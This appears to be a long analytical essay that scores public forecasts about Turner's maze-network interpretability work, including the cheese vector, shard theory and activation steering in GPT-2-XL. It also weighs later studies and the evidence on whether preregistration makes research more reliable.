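Turner lowered the second estimate because he realized that buzzsaws move across the picture. A cheese vector hides cheese only near one place, so one fixed vector would probably not keep hiding a moving saw. He went no lower than 40% because Hilton and colleagues had shown that something like this was possible.

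On 9 March, Turner raised all three credences because of results he had not yet published. He raised the one on language models partly because he had also learned of related work. The main unpublished result was presumably the top-right vector. When Turner described that vector on 31 March, he wrote that readers now had the evidence he had when he wrote down his credence on language models.

These are large movements for five days, and one can check whether they are consistent. If a result E would raise somebody's credence in a claim H, then failing to get E has to lower it, so that the two possibilities average out to the present credence:

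P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Let H be the claim about language models and E the success of the first top-right vector, to which Turner gave 30%. Suppose that he made this forecast between the two dates, which fits his account, and that the success alone took him from 35% to 65%. A failure should then have taken him down to

(0.35 − 0.30 × 0.65) / 0.70 ≈ 0.22

The same calculation for Atari agents gives about 9%, down from 30%. That is a steep fall for the failure of one idea that took five minutes to think of, especially as Turner had given himself a whole day to find something. Either he reacted too strongly to the success, or other evidence accounted for much of the rise. He cites the related work as a second reason for the rise on language models, but gives no second reason for Atari.

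Neither the March post nor the top-right vector post reports a test on an Atari agent or a comparison with the buzzsaw edit. The claim about language models is the only one of the three that the team later tested publicly.

### The questions about language models

At the end of March, Turner announced that the team had done a preliminary investigation of steering in GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Before sharing the results, he again asked readers to make forecasts and not to read anything into the announcement. At least three people answered in the comments. They are called H, I and J here, although any of them could also be one of the seven who answered in the first round. The figures are percentages.

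| Claim | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering works in language models for at least one vector | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| It works better in larger models, all else equal | 55 | 75 | 55 |
| If edits work well, one can combine them | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| If edits work at all, they are hard to make without substantially degrading capabilities | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Team claims a vector for truth-telling | 50 | 10 | 25 |
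| … for love | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| … for accepting death | 80 | 20 | 70 |
| … for speaking French | 85 | 80 | 95 |

The new questionnaire was shorter than the first and more open about who would decide the answers. Next to each of the first four claims, Turner wrote that the team's qualitative judgment would resolve it, which let people know that they were partly forecasting Turner's judgment. Reader I warned that the numbers were therefore predictions of how Turner would resolve the questions, not beliefs about how well the technique would work in future. Reader H gave 50% to the claim about degraded capabilities, mainly because H could not guess what the team would count as "substantial", and asked for specific benchmarks and thresholds. H also wanted to know how hard the team would try, and would have gone down from 85% to 70% on the first claim if the team planned to stop after one attempt.

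All three were least confident about truth-telling on average. H explained that one could probably find vectors that make a model write less fiction or describe fewer conspiracy theories, but doubted that adding these together would make the model more truthful when it produces false statements for some other reason. J worried mainly that a vector for something like niceness might exist only in the layer that determines whether the model is nice, so an arbitrary middle layer would not work.

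Another reader set up prediction markets on Manifold, a site where people bet on questions, to learn which results would surprise the group. Turner had decided against markets because he worried that a visible price would anchor people's answers. He also did not plan to resolve any, because that would prevent later readers from making their own predictions. The reader replied that latecomers could still read the posts in order and forecast as they went. Both points are reasonable, but if nobody resolves a forecast, only the person who made it can learn from it.

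The team published its results on 13 May 2023 in a post called *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector*. GPT-2-XL is the largest version of GPT-2. In one example, the team took the model's activations for "Love", subtracted those for "Hate" and added a multiple of the difference while the model continued a sentence that began with hatred. The continuation became affectionate. This result is enough to make both the first claim and the claim about love true. On the first claim, H scores 0.02, I scores 0.01 and J scores almost 0. On the claim about love, H scores 0.04 and the other two each score 0.09.

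Turner's 65% from 9 March would score 0.12 on the first claim. The readers had more evidence than he did, so it would be unfair to call them better forecasters. By the end of March, they had seen two vectors work in the maze network, and they knew that the team had already tried the method on GPT-2 and still thought it worth writing about.

### How should Turner's own claim resolve?

Turner claimed that steering "can quickly ablate or modify LM values without any gradient updates". Making a model's text more affectionate changes its behaviour, but GPT-2-XL may not have any values to modify. When Turner repeated the claim on 31 March, he replaced "values" with "decision-making influences" and gave a tendency to be nice as an example. The new wording is clearer and easier to satisfy, and the experiment with love and hate fits it well.

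By October 2023, Turner was arguing that vectors for sycophancy and truthfulness could control those properties separately, with little apparent loss of ability. He is hardly a neutral judge, but the prediction uses the word "can", so a few clear successes are enough to make it true, as they were for many of the questions that readers answered about the mouse. The prediction should resolve as true on the later wording, and probably on the original wording too, unless a judge defines "value" strictly.

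What Turner scores then depends on the date.

| Credence | Score if true | Score if false |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, early in the project | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 35%, 4 March | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 65%, 9 March | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The plain average of the three scores is 0.235, barely better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% throughout. But that average gives a low credence he held for five days the same weight as each of the others. Weighting each credence by how long he held it, from January until the GPT-2-XL post in May, gives an average of about 0.15. This seems fairer, because a plain average rewards people for keeping brief doubts to themselves.

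None of this settles how useful activation steering is. Mini and colleagues warned that even if the claim about language models was true, steering "working well or deeply or reliably is another question entirely". Someone choosing a method today would want to know how often steering fails, how much it harms the model's other abilities, and whether it does better than a well-written prompt or a little fine-tuning. Turner published no credences on these questions, so the answers can't change his score.

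### "Extremely prescient"

In 2024, Turner returned to the comments under the March post to "claim the points I earned here". He was prompted by Golden Gate Claude, a version of Anthropic's chatbot that the company briefly offered to the public that May. Anthropic's researchers had amplified a feature inside the model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and the chatbot kept steering conversations back to the bridge.

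Turner wrote that he had been "extremely prescient in predicting the importance and power of activation engineering", another name for the same family of methods. He recalled that in January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work on only a few mazes, he immediately gave a 60% chance that the technique would be "a big deal for LLMs" (large language models).

Turner did publish the 60% figure two months before the GPT-2-XL results. But his prediction was that steering *can quickly modify* a language model's values, and a method can do that without being a big deal. The March post describes him as "ambivalent" about strong versions of the conjecture. It ends with the question of whether one could simply subtract deception from a model, and the answer "Probably not. But maybe." To his credit, Turner quoted the passage on the conjecture in his comment, so anyone who read on could compare the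 wording. His summary still mentions only the January figure, although on 4 March, when he knew more, he thought the claim was more likely false than true.

Golden Gate Claude also doesn't quite match his forecast. Anthropic found the bridge feature with a separate network trained to pick out features from the model's activations, whereas Turner's method just subtracts one run's activations from another's. Both change a model's behaviour by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, which is probably what he had in mind.

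He also wrote that his forecast came well before anyone had used steering vectors in language models. This is hard to reconcile with the March post, where Mini and colleagues cite 2022 work by Subramani and colleagues on a "steering vector difference" technique that changes the style of sentences. The post also names earlier work on a "truth vector" as the inspiration for the cheese vector.

A fairer argument for Turner's foresight would compare him with other people at the time. A 60% forecast leaves a 40% chance of being wrong, so it is not bold in itself. But if most researchers in January 2023 would have given the claim 10%, they would have scored 0.81 against his 0.16. Turner has recalled a conversation in which he predicted the steering results and the other person expected the opposite, so at least one well-informed person apparently disagreed with him. Neither seems to have published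 a number from that conversation. The earliest public forecasts by other people are those of H, I and J, who were all more confident than Turner had ever been.

In the same comment, Turner asked researchers to cite the maze paper and the GPT-2 work, which he thought had received too little credit for the growth of activation steering. Both papers' publication dates show when the work appeared, so his complaint doesn't depend on which credence one counts.

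## Can these predictions tell shard theory from its rivals?

A forecast can come true without supporting the theory behind it. A result supports a theory only as far as the theory made that result more likely than its rivals did. If S is shard theory and E is an experimental result, Bayes' theorem gives the credence one should have in S after seeing E:

P(S | E) = P(S) × P(E | S) / [P(S) × P(E | S) + P(not S) × P(E | not S)]

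In an example with invented numbers, someone starts with a 30% credence in shard theory and thinks E has a 90% chance of happening if the theory is true. If E also has a 65% chance under the rival theories, seeing it raises the credence to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.455), or 37%. If E has only a 20% chance under the rivals, the credence rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or 66%. The forecast and the outcome are the same in both cases, but the credence rises more in the second because the likelihood ratio, P(E | S) / P(E | not S), is 4.5 rather than about 1.4.

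"Not S" covers several theories. The network might have one goal, or it might track only discounted reward. It might also be a collection of rules of thumb that are easy for a convolutional network to learn, and these would be hard to tell from very simple shards.

### Two sub-policies

Five readers gave the team a 60% to 85% chance of concluding that the policy combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part. These figures are overall probabilities, P(E), and the readers didn't say how likely they thought the finding would be if shard theory were false. But P(E) is enough to set a limit. Since P(E | S) can't exceed 1,

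P(S | E) ≤ P(S) / P(E)

A reader who gave shard theory 30% and the finding 60% could raise shard theory to at most 50% after seeing the finding. If the reader had given the finding 85%, the limit would be 35%. The 85% came from G, who may have answered late. Without G, the highest figure is 70%, which gives a limit of 43%. A reader would reach these limits only if they thought shard theory made the finding certain.

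The evidence is weaker still because the readers were predicting what the team would conclude, and a team that likes shard theory might report two sub-policies whether or not the network has them.

### Straight-line distance

Turner's favourite test is better at separating shard theory from one rival, the discounting account. Under that account, straight-line distance has no effect once walking distance is held fixed, so finding an effect would count heavily against it.

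Reader A also expected the effect, but for a different reason. This reader thought a convolutional network would most easily learn a rule for going to nearby cheese, wherever it was in the image, and guessed that "nearby" would mean straight-line distance. Even if talking with the team prompted the guess, the reasoning doesn't depend on shard theory.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the effect has an 80% chance under shard theory, 75% under rules of thumb and 10% under discounting, and that their prior probabilities are 30%, 50% and 20%. Seeing the effect lowers the probability of discounting to 3%. Shard theory rises only to 38%, because the effect is almost as likely under rules of thumb, which rise to 59%.

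The effect is also shaky, as the team's second batch of runs showed. Turner later said the main thing he would change about the March post was presenting this effect as a headline result.

The cheese's distance from the top-right tile has a much more reliable effect, and simple discounting doesn't predict it either. A single-goal model could account for this effect if it made the cheese worth more near the top right. The team doubted that such a model would fit the data well but thought it deserved "a fair shot".

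There is a way to test even these more flexible models. Suppose that in a given maze the cheese is worth V_c and the corner V_t, whatever determines those values. The path between them is L steps long, and the mouse is on it, j steps from the cheese. With a discount factor γ per step, it should head for the cheese when

V_c × γ^j > V_t × γ^(L − j)

As j grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so the preference can switch only once along the path. The mouse heads for the cheese when it is close to it, and for the corner when it is beyond some tile. A mouse that sets off for the cheese and then turns back halfway can't be maximizing any such pair of values. Reader G predicted something similar, that the mouse would end up stuck between the cheese and the corner, but also gave an 80% probability to a single objective.

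Grietzer and Turner weakly suspected that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a maze. They pointed out that vector fields can show this because they cover every tile, while data from decision squares alone can't. The team doesn't seem to have published a count of such reversals. Many reversals would count against any model in which the mouse's values stay fixed within each maze. Shard theory allows reversals without requiring them, so finding none would be little evidence for or against it.

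### Forecasts with conditions attached

A commenter on TurnTrout's invitation asked whether the team had also written down what it expected if a given assumption held and if it failed. The commenter argued that without this, people have a lot of freedom to explain away a wrong prediction and keep the assumptions they are most attached to.

This is a good objection, and it closely fits one of the team's misses. In the regression, the decision square's distance from the training region had the opposite sign to the one the team expected from shard theory, and the team eventually called the result a statistical artifact. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team had written beforehand that the expected sign had an 80% chance if shard theory was true and a 50% chance if it was false. Starting from 30%, the expected sign would have raised the credence in shard theory to 41%, and the opposite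 sign would have lowered it to 15%. The team could still have argued that the regression was unreliable, but everyone would have known how much the credence in shard theory depended on that argument.

The two conditional forecasts are the two likelihoods in Bayes' theorem, so the commenter was asking for the numbers needed to test a theory, but the questionnaire included neither. A shard theorist may also be a poor judge of what the rival theories predict, so it would be better for people who hold those views to supply those numbers.

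The commenter admitted that the method could get complicated. Three separate assumptions that may each hold or fail already produce eight combinations to forecast.

### Does the mouse refute reward maximization?

Under the March post by Mini and colleagues, Turner used the results to argue against a different view. People often say that reinforcement learning selects policies for high reward, and that the network's inductive biases (its tendency to learn some things more easily than others) only break ties among the policies that maximize reward. If so, he argued, the mouse should always go to the cheese, since going to the top-right region without finding the cheese earns nothing. The mouse often goes elsewhere, so he concluded that the result "falsifies the extremely confident versions" of this view.

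One commenter replied, "Does anyone do this?" The commenter argued that if reward came strictly first, a network that simply memorized its training data would nearly always win, and said they had never really seen anyone predict that.

Refuting a view with few supporters barely raises the probability of the other views. Suppose shard theory starts at 30% probability and the strict view accounts for 5% of the remaining 70%, or 3.5 percentage points. If the result rules out the strict view and is equally likely under every other view, shard theory rises to 31%.

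Turner's argument also has a gap. A mouse that goes to the top-right region and then to any cheese it finds there collects the reward in nearly every training maze. Training never rewarded behaviour in other kinds of maze, so even very strong selection for reward could produce a mouse that ignores cheese at the bottom left. The results do count against the narrower claim that the network learned a single goal that would by itself maximize the training reward.

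In mid-2023, Turner cited the mouse's behaviour as evidence against a more specific assumption, made in a paper on whether trained agents will seek power, that an agent learns a goal picked at random from all those that fit the reward in training. He objected that most such goals would send the mouse to arbitrary places once the cheese moved, such as the bottom-left tile, so the observed behaviour would be almost impossibly unlikely under this assumption. He said that before seeing the mouse in unfamiliar mazes, he had registered a prediction that it would tend to go to the top-right region and search harder for cheese once there.

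One of the paper's authors agreed that the assumption doesn't predict how a network will generalize, but said the paper needed it only to predict power-seeking. Turner accepted that he had mixed up the two claims.

A random choice among all compatible goals is an easy rival to beat. Langosco and colleagues' formula gives each reward function a prior weight, and a prior that favours simple goals would put much more weight on the cheese and the corner than on an arbitrary tile. Shard theory would gain less against a rival with that prior.

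Another participant complained that Turner hadn't defined words like "motivation", and that shards might turn out to be subagents with their own utility functions, each active in some contexts. Turner replied that one can grade a prediction even if the reasoning behind it is informal. That is enough to score Turner as a forecaster. But crediting the theory also requires knowing how likely the theory made the result, and two people who reason informally from shard theory may come up with quite different probabilities.

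### Is channel 55 a belief or a motivation?

When the team moved the positive activations in channel 55, the mouse often went to the new place. Mini and colleagues described the channel as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter asked why the channel wasn't simply the mouse's belief about where the cheese is, since that belief is what one would most expect to change when the cheese moves.

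A mouse whose only goal was to get cheese would also go to the wrong place if somebody changed where it believed the cheese was. So if channel 55 holds that belief, successful retargeting is about as likely under a single cheese goal as under shard theory.

Turner replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the network's computation draws the mouse to a target that normally tracks the cheese. On that definition, the signal for the cheese's position is part of the motivation. He added that any motivation must eventually break down into parts that don't look like motivations, and that people would find this strange the first few times they saw it.

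A second reply, probably Grietzer's, gave evidence instead of a definition. Several channels track the cheese, but each seems to push the mouse toward it under slightly different conditions. Channel 42 steers the mouse only in some parts of the maze. Mini also found signs that the later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. A planner with one goal would need only one estimate of the cheese's position, so this is better evidence for shards than the retargeting. It is still preliminary, because the team didn't know when channel 42 would steer the mouse. A network can also compute one estimate from many partial signals.

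The commenter agreed that motivations must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would give much control over a smarter agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, the commenter argued, we may not be able to tell reliably which change in its beliefs would make it, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. Turner agreed, but said he was mainly interested in how training forms motivations, not in this kind of control. Their disagreement was therefore partly about the purpose of the research.

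### The bets that nobody settled

The most useful disagreement took place under the team's April 2023 post on the mouse's behavioural statistics. A critic thought the network was too weak to show how smarter agents make decisions. The critic predicted that as agents improved, describing them as pursuing the cheese would become simpler and more accurate than describing them as collections of shards. The critic expected this to usually happen at or below human-level ability.

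Turner disagreed that the network was weak. The network gets the cheese in nearly every training episode, and so does a version with a quarter as many channels in each layer. When Mini retrained networks with the same architecture, they behaved similarly. Turner thought the architecture, rather than a lack of capacity, made it hard for the network to learn an explicit search. He offered to bet that the shard view would predict even the behavior of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest language model at the time, better than the critic's view would.

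The critic then proposed a test with DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a model of its environment and uses that model to help train its policy. The test was to train it on the same mazes, with the cheese in the same 5×5 region, and measure how often it found cheese placed elsewhere. The critic also predicted that small changes to the training mazes would turn the original kind of network into one that simply finds the cheese.

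| Test | Critic | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 gets the cheese in over 90% of test mazes | 50% | Would be somewhat surprised |
| … in over 99% | 20% | Would be very surprised |
| Network trained with cheese in the top-right 15×15 region gets it over 95% of the time | Yes | Already knew the published result |
| Training with cheese in the top-right or bottom-right 5×5 region | Well over 69% in test mazes | When the mouse misses the cheese, it ends up far to the right, either high or low |
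| Training with cheese on 25 fixed tiles across the maze | Pure cheese-finder | Good chance of something closer to one |

Langosco and colleagues had already measured the success rates needed to check the third prediction. Turner posted them and congratulated the critic on a good prediction. The critic admitted that the test was easy, since a 15×15 region covers every tile in many mazes. Still, Turner had found a few videos in which that network missed the cheese.

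Nobody seems to have published results for the DreamerV3 run or for either change to the training mazes. This is a pity, because the code for DreamerV3 and the maze task was public, and the critic was willing to put up a small bounty for anyone who ran the test. Turner had offered to read up on the algorithm and name odds the following week, but he and the critic never agreed on terms for a bet.

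The bets could have revealed only so much about shard theory, because Turner had conceded that spreading the cheese over 25 tiles might produce something closer to a mouse that seeks cheese everywhere. Shard theory allows a network to have one dominant cheese shard if training rewards it for finding cheese in many places. Turner thought the DreamerV3 experiment was interesting but wouldn't provide much evidence for or against shard theory as applied to language models. A success rate of 95% would have counted more against Turner's forecasting than against the theory.

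### Channels that point the way

Other researchers kept studying the maze network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a July 2023 project from a training course in alignment research, looked for the parts of the network that decide between the cheese and the corner. It started with two mazes that differ by a single wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes, and the sum of its activations was generally larger when the way to the cheese was up.

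When the cheese was in the training region and the total was above 30, the way to the cheese was almost certainly up. In a sample of 1,000 large mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still moved up 95% of the time when the total was high, but that was usually the wrong way to the cheese. Many channels in this layer indicate a direction, either up, right, down or left. According to the project's summary, they point towards the cheese when it is in the training region, and often towards the top right when it is elsewhere.

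To check that channel 121 affects the mouse's choice, the project put the cheese in the bottom-right corner of 1,000 mazes of 15×15 tiles and modified the channel's values. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40% with the original network. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap this big in samples this large. The edited mouse still missed the cheese almost half the time, so channel 121 is only one of the parts involved.

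The project suggests that many components each push for an action, the last layers add up the pushes, and the mouse goes wherever the total push is stronger. A commenter pointed out that this is basically the shard picture. The project's author agreed and wrote, "I didn't think about that while writing the post."

Somebody arrived at this picture without looking for it, which counts in shard theory's favor. But "components push and the network adds up the pushes" describes almost every policy network, whatever it has learned, because the last layer of any such network computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each action. The signposts also fit awkwardly with separate cheese and corner shards, at least this late in the network. The same channel points to the cheese in one maze and the corner in another, so the choice between them seems to happen at least partly in earlier layers.

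The project's guess is that the mixed behaviour may come from the order in which the mouse learned things. It may have learned to go to the corner before it learned to seek cheese, and training may have stopped once it reliably got the cheese, before the older habit disappeared. One could test this by looking at copies of the network saved during training.

Similar evidence comes from outside this network. Dorn et al. (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, trained agents in a simple environment where several goals fitted the training, and found that the agents generally pursued a mixture of them. They suspected that subtle features of the environment decide which goal an agent pursues, which is close to what shard theory expects. Turner had listed among shard theory's claims that one can predict which goal will be active from the situations in which the agent earned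 rewards. But Dorn et al. found the choice "often inexplicable", so mixed goals were easier to find than the rule that determines which one is active.

### How far does the cheese's influence reach?

In September 2024, another researcher tested the claim that shards are active only in some contexts, using the same network in 15×15 mazes without interior walls. Without cheese, the mouse headed clearly for the top right near the edges and corners but showed no clear preference in the middle. Adding cheese in various places changed the mouse's moves near the cheese but made little difference far away. The cheese's effect on the network's later layers fell sharply at a distance of about four tiles along the diagonal.

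This looks like a cheese shard that switches on when the mouse is near, but discounting could also explain it. A mouse four tiles from the cheese along the diagonal is 8 steps away from it. If the cheese is in the bottom-left corner, the mouse is then 20 steps from the top-right corner. A mouse that discounts by 0.999 per step would switch from cheese to corner at that point if it valued the corner 1.2% more than the cheese, since 0.999⁻¹² ≈ 1.012. With discounting this weak, tiny differences in value have large effects on the mouse's choices.

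Moving the cheese makes the test harder to pass. If the cheese were in the top-left corner and the values stayed the same, the discounting mouse would go for the cheese from anywhere along the left edge, even from 14 steps away, and from nowhere else. The researcher reported that distant regions stayed largely unaffected wherever the cheese was, which fits a local pull better than discounting. However, the researcher judged this by looking at vector fields, and the network never trained in mazes without walls.

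The researcher also used the theory to make a forecast that failed. If the cheese shard is inactive when the mouse is far from the cheese, the later layers should contain little information about the cheese, so linear probes there should have trouble detecting it. The researcher expected accuracy to drop suddenly at some layer. Instead, the probes were perfectly accurate in most layers and still about 90% accurate at the policy head. At the layer where Turner had made the cheese vector, a single activation was enough to detect whether cheese was present.

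The write-up concludes that the network always detects the cheese but acts on it only when it is nearby, and treats the findings as support for contextual activation. This may well be right, since a network can carry information without using it. But if so, the theory would have fit the results whether or not accuracy dropped, which is the problem the commenter on conditional forecasts had described.

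The same probes come close to answering one of the open items in the original questionnaire. At the cheese vector's layer, probes with access to 10,000 activations predicted the distance between mouse and cheese with an R² of 0.98. The item asked about the cheese's coordinates, so this result doesn't settle it, but it suggests the readers' credences of 60% to 80% were cautious.

### An agent with four targets

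More recently, a master's student extended the work to Heist, the game that reader G had been studying. The agent must collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The student trained a smaller network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps, then put it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm.

The agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time, although doing so no longer served any purpose in this maze. An agent that wanted only the gem would have gone straight to it. This agent kept the habit that training had rewarded, much as shard theory would suggest, but an agent that had learned a fixed routine would do the same.

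The network's internals fit shard theory less well. Turner had also claimed that each goal consists of small circuits that one can manipulate separately, and the maze network's cheese channels seemed to support this. In Heist, the student found no such division in the layers that pick the target. The same channels responded to all four objects in nearly the same pattern, and the level of activation showed which object was the current target. Adding the same constant to every activation in a layer changed the agent's choice.

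| Layer | Constant added | Most common effect on the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Blue key, 93% |
| 4 | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| 4 | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| 2 | +0.3 | Red key, 75% |

The student traced this to strongly negative activations, which mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit. These activations fade as the agent collects the keys, so raising all the activations makes the network's state look like a later stage of the game, when the blue key is already gone. That explains the switch to green, but the student couldn't fully explain why lowering the activations sends the agent to the red key. In a more direct test, the student set the activations in three arms of the cross to zero, and the agent went to the remaining arm every time.

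To check whether separate goals were mixed together in the same channels, the student trained sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks meant to split activations into distinct features. The autoencoders showed the same shared pattern and no separate feature for each object.

A defender of shard theory can say that the four targets are still contextually activated goals that share circuits. The definition of a shard allows this reply, but the reply makes the claim about separate circuits hard to refute. The change from dedicated to shared channels may also have causes other than the number of goals, because the maze and Heist networks differ in size and training, and most of the Heist results come from a single saved copy of one network.

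## Does recording predictions make research more reliable?

The maze forecasts did little to distinguish shard theory from its rivals, but recording them could still have made the research more reliable. When TurnTrout asked readers for forecasts, he used the word "preregistration", which covers several practices that guard against different errors. The evidence is much better for some of these practices than for others.

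| Practice | Error it should prevent | In the maze project |
|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts, written before each experiment | Hindsight bias | The team's bookings |
| Public forecasts by outsiders | Results that seem more or less novel than they were | The readers' answers |
| A preregistered analysis plan | Flexible analysis, where researchers choose the method after seeing which one gives a good result | None published |

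### Private forecasts and memory

*I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1975) reports the classic experiment on hindsight bias, which used recorded forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probabilities of various outcomes. After the trips, they tried to recall their estimates. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the outcomes they believed had happened.

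All these students had written down a forecast, but that didn't prevent memory errors, which only the experimenters' copy revealed. A private forecast helps if its author rereads it, and it helps other people only if they can read it too. A written record can expose slips such as Turner's recollection that he had predicted steering would be "a big deal for LLMs", when the published claim was narrower.

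Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, found a related effect with descriptions of scientific studies. People who were told that a study had produced a certain result thought the result more likely to recur than people who only had to imagine it. The bias shrank, but didn't disappear, when people had to consider how the study could have turned out differently. The bias matters for research because someone who thinks a result was inevitable has less reason to repeat the experiment. The maze team repeated its regressions, and the effect of straight-line distance became less certain.

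Neither experiment followed working researchers through a project. They are good evidence that hindsight bias exists and that recording predictions can expose it, but they don't show that researchers who record predictions choose better experiments or make fewer mistakes.

### Outsiders' forecasts and novelty

Authors have an incentive to present a result as surprising, and readers who have just learned the result tend to think it was obvious. Forecasts from people who haven't seen the result give a baseline for judging both impressions. They can also make a null result more interesting if most people expected an effect.

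The best-known large study of such forecasts is *Predicting Experimental Results* by DellaVigna and Pope (2018). People recruited online earned points by pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes, with different kinds of pay and encouragement. The forecasters saw the results of three versions of the task and predicted the average number of points in fifteen others. The average forecast of 208 academic experts came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Experts with more citations or higher academic rank did no better. As a group, the experts beat non-experts at predicting the size of the effects, but not at ranking the fifteen versions from best to worst.

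Simple algebra explains why averaging helps. If forecaster i gives probability pᵢ, the average forecast is p̄ and the outcome is o, then

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the forecasters' average score, and the improvement equals the variance of their forecasts. Five readers gave 60%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 85% to the claim that the maze team would report at least two sub-policies. Their scores average 0.111, and their mean forecast of 68% scores 0.102, where lower is better. The improvement is small because the readers mostly agreed. Averaging can't remove an error that everybody shares, such as the readers' belief that retargeting would need a large edit.

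DellaVigna and Pope's result may not apply to interpretability. Their forecasters had three results to work from, and all fifteen of their predictions were of the same kind of number. The maze readers had no results to work from, and their questions ranged from linear probes to the nature of the network's goals. The study also shows that experts' forecasts contain information, but not that collecting them makes the research better.

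Researchers now also ask AI models for forecasts of this kind. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends them for interpreting results and deciding which experiments are worth their cost, because AI predictions have correlated strongly with observed effects in some settings. It also advises checking whether the predictions systematically overstate effect sizes. A forecaster can rank every treatment correctly and still predict effects twice as large as the real ones.

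### Analysis plans and positive results

Flexible analysis is a problem even for honest researchers. With a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive in k independent tests is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

Eleven independent tests at the 5% level have a 43% chance of producing at least one false positive when there are no real effects. The first maze regression had eleven factors, but they are strongly correlated, so this figure doesn't apply to them directly. Eleven factors also allow 2,047 different regressions, depending on which factors are included. A plan that names one regression in advance prevents researchers from choosing among them after seeing the results, or at least lets readers see when the researchers depart from the plan.

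The most striking evidence comes from registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the question and methods before anyone collects data and promises to publish the study whatever the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The result for the first hypothesis in each article was positive in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

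A small model shows how odd the 96% is. If a share π of the tested hypotheses is true, and a test detects a true effect with probability w and a false one with probability α, then the expected share of positive results is

πw + (1 − π)α

With w = 80% and α = 5%, the rate of positive results can't exceed 80%, even if every hypothesis is true. A rate of 44% would mean that about 52% of the hypotheses were true. If both groups of papers had got positive results 44% of the time, and the whole difference came from unpublished failures, journals would have published only about one in thirty of the negative results from ordinary studies. Flexible analysis would reduce the number of missing papers needed to explain the gap, because it turns some negative results into positive ones.

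But the two groups may not have tested equally plausible hypotheses. Many early registered reports were replications, and researchers may prefer the format when they doubt an effect. Scheel and colleagues consider several explanations and call a reduction in publication bias or false positives "a plausible factor", which seems about right for a comparison without random assignment. In *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, O'Mahony (2023) wrote that there was still relatively little evidence that the format was working as intended, and set out to build a database pairing registered reports with closely matched ordinary papers. Matching should remove some of the difference in topics, but it can't remove differences in what researchers privately expected.

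Registered reports also combine two remedies, a fixed plan and guaranteed publication. Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, attribute much of the distortion in the literature to journals that choose studies based on their results. A plan alone doesn't solve that, since researchers can still leave a disappointing study unpublished.

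Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, looked more broadly at preregistered publications, including registered reports. They found positive results in 64% of these, compared with 79% of publications without preregistration, and median effect sizes of 0.16 and 0.36 respectively. Average effect sizes were similar in registered reports (0.18) and other preregistered papers (0.22). This suggests that ordinary preregistration also helps, but the comparison is again observational, and careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

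All of this evidence is from psychology, where samples are usually small and data are expensive to collect again. The maze team could easily generate thousands of new mazes, so the sampling error that produces many false positives in psychology was a smaller danger. But the team still had plenty of freedom to choose which network, mazes and measure of success to report.

### Can a plan repair a weak theory?

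In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. If a theory clearly implies a prediction, anyone can check the derivation before or after the experiment, so preregistering it adds little. If the theory implies nothing definite, the researchers' choice of prediction is partly arbitrary, and recording it in advance doesn't make it less arbitrary. They also object to treating preregistration as a mark of quality, because a statistical test can be well planned even when the theory it tests is poor.

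The maze team had an expectation about the effect of the decision square's distance from the training region. A longer distance makes the situation less familiar but also lengthens the walk to the corner, so a shard theorist could explain either a positive or a negative effect. A preregistered prediction would have stopped the team from switching between these explanations, but it wouldn't have shown which one follows from shard theory, and probably neither does.

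*Preregistration Is Hard, And Worthwhile* (Nosek et al., 2019) argues for the practice. It treats planning as a skill that researchers get better at, and accepts departures from a plan if researchers report them. Writing a plan can also reveal gaps in a theory. If the maze team had tried to state which regression would test its expectation, it would have had to decide whether to hold the walk to the corner fixed, and so would have distinguished between the two stories above before the data arrived.

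*The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* (Lakens, 2019) gives a different reply, arguing that preregistration lets other people judge how severe a test was. A severe test would probably have shown the claim to be wrong if it were wrong. Readers can't judge this from the final paper alone, because they don't know how many other analyses the authors would have accepted as support. This defence seems better to me because it doesn't require planning to improve anyone's theory.

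Both sides can accept much of the argument in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* (Haeffel, 2022). Nearly all published hypotheses in psychology are reported as supported, so either nearly all the theories are right or the literature is biased, and failed replications point to bias. Haeffel wants better theories and "strong inference", meaning experiments whose possible outcomes would each rule out some rival explanation. For the maze network, this would have meant asking defenders of each rival account for predictions, as the comment on conditional forecasts under TurnTrout's invitation implied.

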